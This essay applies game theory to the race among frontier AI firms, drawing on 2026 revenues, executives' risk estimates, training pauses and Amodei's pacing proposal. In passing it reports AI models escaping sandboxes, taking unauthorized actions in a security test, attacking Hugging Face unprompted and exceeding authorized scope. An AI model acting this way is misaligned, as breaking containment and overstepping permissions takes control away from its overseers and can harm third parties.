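In the LessWrong model, a firm prefers joint restraint to racing alone once AI is dangerous enough, and that threshold depends on the ratio of W, what the firm gains by winning, to |D|, what it loses in a catastrophe. Outsiders could only guess at either value until late 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public and had to publish its accounts. They can now estimate part of W, but |D| depends mostly on whose losses the firm counts.

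### What the firms earn, spend and sell for

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). By the end of October, its run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

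The figures for OpenAI are less certain. Its third-quarter results come from investor documents seen by The Wall Street Journal and described in Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. CNA's *OpenAI posts steep losses even as quarterly revenue rises to $10 billion* reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about them. OpenAI's valuation comes from an unnamed source in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

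| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | About $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, same quarter | 11% | −109% |
| Annualized revenue, October 2026 | About $81 billion | About $50 billion |
| Valuation, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion at the offer price; about $2 trillion when trading opened | $1.25 trillion |

Companies rarely have quarterly results or run rates audited, and each chooses which costs to leave out of an "adjusted" margin. Landymore (2026) points out in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI's annualized figure was $20 billion lower than the one it had given investors a month earlier. By the time The Korea Times published *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), Anthropic's shares had fallen from $111.50 to about $99, which values the company at about $1.8 trillion.

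Google and xAI belong to larger companies, so the market does not price them separately, but their parents' spending gives some idea of the stakes. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up company guidance for 2026 and gets $720–740 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, with Google accounting for $195–205 billion. SpaceX, which owns xAI, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Much of this money buys capacity to serve customers, so it does not show what the companies would pay to be first. Investors do not always reward the spending. The four companies in Fitzgerald's total lost almost $900 billion in market value after reporting third-quarter results.

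A firm's valuation is a poor guide to how much it would gain by winning. The valuation reflects what investors think the firm is worth while every firm races, which is closest to P in the payoff table. The temptation to race depends on how much more the firm would be worth if it raced alone. Suppose that four firms are each worth $1.5 trillion. Investors could reach that valuation in two ways. They might expect each firm to keep a quarter of a $6 trillion market, in which case leading adds little. Or they might expect one firm to take the whole $6 trillion and think each is equally likely to be that firm, in which case a firm that could make sure of winning would gain $4.5 trillion.

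### How much depends on being first

Leads in AI have been short. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, found that the median lead lasted about seven weeks from February 2024 to June 2026. Rankings like Epoch's cover only models that outsiders can test, so a firm may have led for longer with a model it had not released.

A lead of that length is worth little if it never grows. In Gan's baseline, a firm seven weeks ahead of two level rivals has about a 36% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% with no head start.

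Sales do seem to follow the best model, though. Anthropic told investors that new models drive customer demand, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of launches is inherent to staying at the frontier, according to Axadle's *Anthropic Warns AI May Pose Existential Risks to Humanity in IPO Filing*. In the third quarter, customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's new one was impressive, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's blog post on the filing. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% that quarter, after more than doubling the quarter before, judging by the nine-month total. If it had doubled again, Anthropic would have taken in about $6 billion more.

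Some of that slowdown had other causes. Jin reports that OpenAI cut prices to win market share, and thezvi also mentions seasonal effects and a problem with data retention. Anthropic still grew 45% in a bad quarter, which suggests that a firm in a young market can fall behind, at least briefly, and keep growing quickly. OpenAI grew only slightly faster, at about 50%, and from a smaller base. Anthropic's growth also didn't clearly pick up once it had a stronger model. Its October run rate was about a fifth above its annualized third-quarter revenue, which is no faster than its growth during that quarter.

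Total revenue does not measure how many customers a firm has lost to rivals, and losing even a few could matter a great deal. Anthropic gets a large portion of its revenue from a small number of customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic through xAI.

A seven-week lead would matter far more if AI systems took over AI research. If automation made research ten times faster, the leader could do in those seven weeks what now takes 70 weeks. Anthropic's core business plan, as thezvi reads it, is to "close the loop" in this way, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed.

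Faster research would not by itself make a lead permanent. A follower that automates its own research seven weeks after the leader stays seven weeks behind, however fast both of them go. But the gap in capability keeps growing, and the leader might use it to shut the follower out, perhaps by winning most of the customers and computing power. Long contracts would make that harder, because a firm could not easily take over capacity that another company had already reserved. Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, according to Fitzgerald. Nobody has yet seen a firm with fully automated research compete against one without it, so winning could be worth close to nothing or several times a firm's present value.

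### The price of slowing down alone

Long contracts also make it more expensive to hold back. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. It expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year, which is more than its October run rate. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed. Slower growth than it expects could therefore strain its finances and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

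Anthropic could still afford a short slowdown. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026. It then received about $79 billion from the share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and raised another $26 billion privately. Together, these sums would cover about two years of its commitments without any revenue. If it slowed down alone for a few months, it would probably lose customers but survive. OpenAI's third-quarter loss exceeded its revenue, so it depends more heavily on investors who expect it to keep growing.

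### What an accident would cost

Even an accident far short of a catastrophe could hurt a firm through lawsuits, lost customers, stricter regulation or a halt in training while it fixed the fault. Advocacy groups are already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, Moran reports. Anthropic has warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier firm could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News. The firm that causes an accident would therefore bear only part of the harm, and its rivals would bear some of the rest.

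Costs of this size are unlikely to deter a firm that thinks it can win the whole race. If |D| is the cost of an ordinary accident and W is the prize, the LessWrong model implies that a firm is tempted to race alone when the probability of an accident is below p\* = W / (W + |D|). If an accident costs a tenth of the prize, p\* is 91%, so the firm is tempted to race alone unless an accident is almost certain.

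The costs matter more for a single release. Suppose releasing a model early would earn a firm an extra $6 billion, roughly what Anthropic may have missed in its bad quarter, and an accident would cost it $30 billion. The crossover is then 17%. A two-week pause in training also matters at this scale, since it uses up more than a quarter of a typical stay at the top.

### The chances that executives have given

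Several leaders of frontier firms have said publicly how likely they think a catastrophe is:

| Who | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023 | 10–25% that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization |
| Elon Musk, xAI | February 2025 | 20% that AI annihilates humanity |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | No number, but "definitely non-zero" |
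| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% that things go "really, really badly" |

Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the chance of catastrophe is not zero. In May 2023, he, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Axadle reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

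These opinions are about different events. Amodei's "really badly" could include outcomes that most people would survive, while Musk was talking about extinction. None of the estimates exactly matches the p in the LessWrong model. The executives were judging the world as they saw it, with several firms racing, but the temptation to race alone depends on the danger from a lone racer, which may be lower.

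### Whose losses count

The inputs to the comparison are of very different quality:

| Quantity | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Revenue, spending and contracts | Company reports, mostly unaudited, and some unnamed sources |
| How often the lead changes hands | Measurement, for models that outsiders can test |
| A firm's value in the present race | Investors' opinion, as shown in prices |
| Chance of catastrophe | Opinion |
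| How much worse catastrophe is than winning is good | A value judgment |
| Extra value of racing alone | Unknown |
| Whether automated research would make a lead permanent | Unknown |

We first assume that a company can lose only its own value, and that this equals the prize for winning. The table compares such a company with people who think catastrophe is 9 or 99 times as bad as winning is good. It shows the payoff each would expect from racing alone, in multiples of the prize, where joint restraint is worth 0.

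| Size of the loss, compared with the prize | Crossover (p\*) | Racing alone at a 5% chance of catastrophe | Racing alone at a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (company's own value) | 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 9 times | 10% | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| 99 times | 1% | −4.00 | −24.00 |

If losing is as bad as winning is good, and the chance of catastrophe is Amodei's 25%, then the company is in a prisoner's dilemma and would race even if it were certain its rival would hold back. A person who agrees with the company about the technology but gives catastrophe 9 times the weight of winning is in an assurance game. That person would hold back if the rival were at least 33% likely to do the same.

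Turning the formula around gives the weight at which a given chance of catastrophe removes the temptation to race alone:

**|D| / W = (1 − p) / p**

At Amodei's 25% chance of catastrophe, joint restraint is better than racing alone if catastrophe is more than 3 times as bad as winning is good. The threshold is 4 times at Musk's 20% and 19 times at 5%. Anyone who shares Amodei's or Musk's view of the danger and puts even a modest weight on human survival should therefore prefer joint restraint. The case for a prisoner's dilemma is much stronger if the firm acts only for its shareholders, or if a lone racer is much less likely to cause a catastrophe than these estimates suggest.

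The company's 50% is uncertain because it assumes that the firm's own value equals the prize. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, the crossover is 75% if winning would add $4.5 trillion, but 25% if it would add only $0.5 trillion. A company with a large existing business has more to lose. Google's parent, Alphabet, was still worth more than $3 trillion after its shares fell in October 2026. If AI leadership would add $1.5 trillion to a company worth $3 trillion, the crossover is 33%. On commercial grounds alone, Google should therefore be slightly more willing to accept joint restraint than a firm that sells only AI.

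### Why a company's loss has a ceiling

Company law keeps a firm's loss well below society's. Shareholders in a limited company can lose their investment but do not have to pay the company's debts, and the company cannot pay out more than it has. A firm worth $1.5 trillion loses the same amount whether its system does $2 trillion of damage or $200 trillion, and the victims bear the rest.

Suppose such a firm could gain $1.5 trillion by racing alone, with a 10% chance of an accident that does $20 trillion of damage. The firm can lose at most its own $1.5 trillion, so racing alone is worth an expected $1.2 trillion and breaks even at a 50% chance of an accident. If its owners had to pay for all the damage, racing alone would have an expected loss of $650 billion and would break even at a 7% chance. Limited liability turns what would be an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, without changing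 how dangerous the technology is. It has no effect when the firm can pay for the damage in full.

Insurance can restore some of the missing incentive, because insurers charge more for riskier conduct. But according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole insurance industry. Lenders also charge more for risk, but only for risks that affect whether they get their money back. thezvi observes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. A lender therefore has no reason to charge extra for that possibility.

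A firm that bears only part of the loss from a catastrophe also gets only part of the benefit from preventing it. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety work are unclear, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. The low share is consistent with most of the benefit going to outsiders, but some safety work depends more on skilled people than on computing power.

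### Hopes of a longer life

The people who run a company can lose much more than the company can, including their lives, and they may also hope for more than it can earn. After Anthropic's listing, Amodei spoke about losing his father to a disease that later became curable, and about how AI could speed up medical progress, according to Hindustan Times. He and his six co-founders together already held shares worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, The Korea Times reports. Doubling that wealth would probably change their lives less than several extra decades of health.

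Such hopes raise the value of a safe win by any firm, because a cure helps people whoever develops it. Suppose a person values winning at 1, losing at −1 and catastrophe at −9, which puts the crossover at a 10% risk of catastrophe. If safe AI also brings this person medical benefits worth 2, winning is worth 3 and losing is worth 1, and the crossover rises to 25%. At risks between 10% and 25%, the person is now tempted to race alone. Below about 18%, the person even prefers joint racing to joint restraint, which moves the game from a prisoner's dilemma towards deadlock.

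This calculation assumes that restraint means giving up the medical benefits for good, but a pause would only postpone them. Amodei suggested in his September essay that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A person in their early forties in a rich country has roughly a 0.3% chance of dying in a given year, so they would have about a 0.6% chance of dying during a two-year delay and missing the benefits. If the delay lowered the chance of a fatal catastrophe by one percentage point, it would improve their odds of living to see the benefits. At 80, the chance of dying is about 5% a year, and the same delay would have to lower the risk by about ten percentage points to offset that.

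## What firms have said and done about slowing down

The sums at stake are too uncertain to identify the game, but firms also reveal something by how they act. Each game predicts what a firm will say about joint restraint and what it will do once its rivals hold back:

| Game | What the firm says about joint restraint | What it does if rivals verifiably hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Praises it and may ask for binding rules | Races |
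| Assurance game | Offers to hold back if others do | Holds back |
| Deadlock | Has no reason to want it | Races, and refuses even a matched offer |

A prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game look alike until rivals hold back. Even then, a firm in a prisoner's dilemma might keep an agreement for years because it fears that breaking it would restart the race.

### Promises and costly signals

In the assurance game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, even a firm that intends to race does better if its rival holds back, getting 3 instead of 2. It therefore has a reason to promise restraint even if it is lying, as the economist Robert Aumann argued about such games in 1990. A promise from Skyrms's hunter is easier to believe, because his hare is worth 3 whatever his partner does and he gains nothing by misleading his partner. An AI firm that races does gain from misleading its rival, because it takes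 customers from a rival that slows down.

Game theorists call such promises cheap talk. An action is better evidence if a firm that planned to race would not find it worth taking. Suppose a pause costs a firm c and makes its rival more likely to hold back by d. A firm that intends to race anyway gains d(T − P) from misleading its rival, so the pause rules out a bluff only if

**c > d(T − P)**

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a pause that makes the rival 20 percentage points more likely to hold back is worth 0.4 to a firm that is bluffing. The pause could be a bluff if the firm loses less than that by pausing. A firm might also pause for reasons unrelated to its rivals, such as a fault in its own systems.

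### Conditional statements and safety policies

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. He said he thought he would. Amodei, also at Davos, said he would prefer a slower timetable, but that foreign rivals were building the same technology at a similar pace. He was confident that he and Hassabis could work something out if export controls on chips took those rivals out of the race.

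Both chief executives were describing an assurance game. But Hassabis's condition was so unlikely to be met that he gave up nothing by agreeing to it. Semafor reports that both suggested no single AI company could slow development without help from regulators, which a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would also say.

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing more dangerous models. Under the old policy, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Version 3.0 replaced that pledge with more flexible responses and made a pause depend on whether Anthropic had a significant lead. According to Semafor, one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

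An unconditional pledge to pause commits a firm to holding back alone (S) if its rivals race. In both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, racing is better for the firm than holding back alone, so it would want to drop the pledge. In an assurance game, it might then promise to pause if its rivals did. Anthropic's condition about its lead is different because a firm far ahead can pause without being overtaken, so it risks little even if nobody else slows down.

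Other firms' policies also refer to rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and must announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework warns that its measures may protect society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection. Both clauses deal with less careful rivals, and neither commits the firm to matching a more careful one, as an assurance game requires.

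On 5 June, Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown but did not pause on its own, according to The Next Web. Four days later it released Claude Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark and briefly gave Anthropic the best publicly available model. A firm that wanted all firms to slow down, but did not expect its rivals to do so, would act this way in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game.

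### The pauses of the summer

OpenAI was the first to stop some of its training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Nolan (2026) puts the pause at two weeks.

About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. According to Nolan, it did so after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude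 took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

OpenAI and Anthropic both had failures of their own to fix when they paused, and Anthropic's pause may have begun before OpenAI announced its own. Neither company said it would stay paused only if the other did. The title of Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presents OpenAI's pause as a concession to a rival, which could make Anthropic's pause look like a response.

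A firm that has just had an accident has a reason of its own to stop. Suppose, as before, that an early release is worth the risk only if the chance of an accident is below 17%. If a first accident raises the firm's estimate from 10% to 25%, it should delay regardless of what its rivals do. The summer pauses therefore show that firms will delay to avoid their own losses, which they would do in any of the games.

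### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

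His plan had three steps:

| Step | Who must act | What Anthropic promised to do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Give embedded evaluators employee-like access | Each frontier firm | All of it |
| Set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Frontier firms in democracies, with government support | Nothing |
| Coordinate with authoritarian governments | The US and other democracies | Nothing |

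The first step helps outsiders check what a firm is doing but does not slow it down. Amodei left slowing down to the second step, when others would do so too. He wrote that a coordinated strategy would gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage. A firm that wanted joint restraint but feared acting alone would divide the steps this way in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader loses less from a slowdown that binds everyone, because its rivals cannot use the time to overtake it.

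Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and said OpenAI would adopt independent evaluators as well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also said pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. That confidence benefits OpenAI too, so he might have accepted the drawbacks without expecting anything in return from Anthropic.

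Hassabis also supported the proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk of xAI first replied, "Dario is right." He later said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Firms that only withheld models from the public could still use them to build the next ones. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concludes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan.

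None of the replies specified a speed, a starting date or a condition for slowing down, so rivals had no offer to accept. Some forms of coordination could also break competition law, and *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver. President Donald Trump, whose government would have to grant one, rejected a slowdown. But Amodei also said that companies could begin setting voluntary standards together while they waited for laws.

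The firms kept releasing models. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra nine days before Amodei's essay, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after it, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. These releases are weak evidence of whether the executives meant what they said, because the companies had done most of the work on the models before Amodei wrote the essay. The training runs they started after September are better evidence, but outsiders usually learn of them much later.

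### OpenAI's second pause

Later in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days.

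In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that this pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage and that it has to make such decisions without knowing what standards its rivals apply. Eleven days is a little over a fifth of the seven weeks that a lead typically lasts. OpenAI accepted that loss without asking its rivals to do the same, but it again had an urgent problem of its own to fix. It restarted when it was satisfied with its defences, and nothing it said suggested that a longer pause by Anthropic or Google would have led it to wait longer.

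OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Shelving a finished model costs more than making a statement because it gives up revenue. But customers would blame OpenAI for a model that exceeded its instructions, so the company had a commercial reason to withhold it. OpenAI could also keep learning from the model internally.

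### A pledge that OpenAI partly matched

Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman then said OpenAI would do the same. This is the closest the firms have come to a matched offer, and outsiders could see whether each company followed through.

Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, which studies biological risks.

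OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls them credible partners and welcomes the voluntary arrangement, but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI described the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company is backing away from the pledge, though he hopes the pilot will lead to employee-level access.

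Promising to match a rival and then delivering less fits a prisoner's dilemma. However, OpenAI's agreements covered only a first phase, and the company may have needed more time. The pledge was also too small a test to show how firms rank T and R, because a firm that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy and staff time but can keep racing at full speed.

### A delay without an accident

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, gave an early outline for legislation and described steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines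 plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the delay.

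This is stronger evidence than the summer pauses, because Anthropic slowed its training without an accident forcing it to. The six weeks were almost as long as a typical lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called them "very substantial" in a race where American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

The estimated loss from a delay is smaller in Gan's illustrative model. If three firms start level and one arrives six weeks late, the late firm's chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to 31%, and its expected stake falls by 3% to 4%. In the simple game built from the same numbers, a racing firm loses less than 0.02 units by delaying, but would gain about 1.7 units if both rivals held back while it kept racing. A firm would therefore benefit from delaying as a bluff if the delay made that outcome about one percentage point more likely,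 though six weeks of caution might not persuade rivals to give up nearly all their capability research.

A small delay doesn't rule out a prisoner's dilemma either. In Gan's baseline, a racing firm has chosen the speed at which a little more safety is worth as much to it as a slightly bigger lead, so going slightly slower leaves it almost no worse off. Anthropic also benefits directly from some of the work it is doing during the delay. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and better security makes its models harder to steal.

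Investors did not seem alarmed. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. A movement of that size could easily hide a 3% or 4% loss from the announcement, and the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before.

### What Anthropic will do alone and what it wants from a law

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

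Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more model generations separate the start of recursive self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability. Waiting 14 days each time would add at most 84 days, and probably less, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Under the legal limit Amodei proposes, the same six waits would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two he had hoped for in September.

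The gap suggests that Anthropic will accept a delay four to six times as long if its rivals must accept it too. But a firm could be expected to do this in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. To show which game it is in, Anthropic would have to say whether it would wait 60 days if it could see OpenAI and Google doing so voluntarily.

Amodei calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first and partly because he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. A company could therefore favour a modest joint slowdown but oppose a joint pause, so whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game may depend on how much restraint is proposed.

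He also gives a reason for acting first that does not depend on a bargain. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If staff and customers reward caution, a firm loses less by holding back alone. But Amodei is the only source for how well this works, and a practice that attracts recruits without slowing research is much easier to copy than a delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic tries to influence others by staying near the front, which pushes them to race towards superintelligence as well.

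Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it does not. Even if Amodei is right, those sacrifices would show that Anthropic cares about more than profit, but not how it would treat a rival that had agreed to slow down.

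### Whether anyone has tested an offer

As of early December 2026, no frontier firm appears to have made a rival a specific, verifiable offer of mutual restraint. Anthropic's delay came closest, but its length depends on Anthropic's own progress, not on what others do. Within hours, OpenAI issued a statement proposing shared safety standards and flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. OpenAI did not announce a matching delay or an agreement with rivals.

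According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, and the last of them leads a ranking of coding agents. Anthropic did not announce its delay until 30 November, so Google could not have been taking advantage of Anthropic's restraint unless it had learned of the delay privately.

OpenAI's pauses became public sooner, but they were too short to show how rivals would respond. A competitor that wanted to exploit a two-week pause would need to find more computing power or start a larger training run, and OpenAI would be training again before either helped. There would also have been little time to check that the pause was real before matching it. Anthropic's delay is longer, and its rivals now know about it. They have until at least January to speed up, slow down or ask what Anthropic would do if they waited too.

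## What one firm that will not stop does to the others

Even if OpenAI matched Anthropic's delay, Anthropic would still have to worry about Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers. Suppose a firm in an assurance game has five rivals and thinks each is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold back is then only 59% (0.9⁵). In the LessWrong model, that is enough for a firm that needs 44% confidence to hold back, but not for one that needs 81%. To reach 81%, the firm would have to be about 96% sure of each rival.

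A single unreliable rival greatly lowers the chance that all rivals hold back. If four rivals are each 90% likely to hold back and the fifth is 50% likely, the chance that all five do falls to 33%. If the fifth is a committed racer, a firm that will race whatever the others do, the chance is zero, however reliable the other four are.

Rivals that watch one another, or answer to the same government, may not decide independently. If five rivals are each 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all of them do is 90% when they always make the same choice and 50% when no two ever race at the same time. A firm that needs to be 81% confident that all its rivals will hold back could therefore hold back itself in the first case but not in the second.

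All these figures assume that one racer is enough to spoil everyone else's restraint.

### A rival that may never stop

The mere possibility that a rival will never stop can change how a firm behaves. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that start level and advance at the same speed until they stop. Stopping is permanent. Disaster can strike only while at least one firm is still advancing, because the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. Each firm is either rational or certain never to stop, and neither knows which kind its rival is. If one firm stops, the other finds out only after a random delay.

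In the main example, a firm's expected payoff per unit of current profit is 10 if both firms stop at once (R), 1.67 if it races forever and its rival stops (T), 1.18 if both race forever (P), and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does (S). This is an assurance game, and a firm that had to choose once and for all would do better to stop if it thought its rival was more than about 5% likely to stop.

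The firms can do better than choose once and for all, and this makes cooperation harder. Suppose they agree to stop at the same moment. A firm can cheat by racing on until it has confirmation that its rival has stopped, and only then stopping itself. Let W be the payoff from doing this against a rational rival, and p the probability that the rival is rational. The firm should stop as agreed if

p(R − W) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S)

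This is the same condition that gives the ordinary confidence threshold, with W in place of T. A firm that waits for confirmation ends up safe, so W is larger than T and the firm needs more confidence.

Alternatively, one firm can stop first and hope that the other follows. Let F be its payoff if a rational rival stops on finding out. Going first is worthwhile if

pF + (1 − p)S ≥ P

Solving each condition for p gives two thresholds:

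**Stopping together: p ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − W))**

**Stopping first: p ≥ (P − S) / (F − S)**

If news of a stop takes two units of time to arrive on average, W is 5.45 and F is 3.24. The thresholds are then 8.7% and 17.4%, which divide trust into three zones:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Race forever in every equilibrium |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Stop at once in one equilibrium, race forever in another |
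| Above 17.4% | Become less likely to race forever as trust rises |

In the lowest zone, disaster is certain even if both firms are in fact rational. In the highest zone, Fudenberg and Koh find that the chance of two rational firms never stopping is at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds that the rival is rational. If each firm thinks its rival has a 50% chance of being rational, that limit is about 4%.

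The thresholds are low because, in this example, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. If firms had less to gain from stopping together, they would need more trust in one another to do it.

Slow news alone does much less damage. If each firm knew that the other was rational, racing forever would be an equilibrium only when the average delay exceeded 15 units of time, and stopping at once would also be an equilibrium. If news were also instant, both firms would stop at once in every equilibrium.

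### When faster detection backfires

Each firm would rather stop second. Faster news about whether rivals have stopped makes stopping first safer, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also means a firm loses less by cheating on a joint stop, because a firm that waits for confirmation races only briefly before getting it.

At a fixed level of trust, speeding up detection can therefore end cooperation before it restores it. With an 8.3% chance that the rival is rational, the example gives these results:

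| Average delay before a firm learns of a stop | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 units | Stop at once or race forever |
| 0.56 to 2.3 units | Race forever |
| Less than 0.56 units | One may stop first and the other follow |

Even with instant detection, at this level of trust the ceiling on the chance that two rational firms race forever is still 30%.

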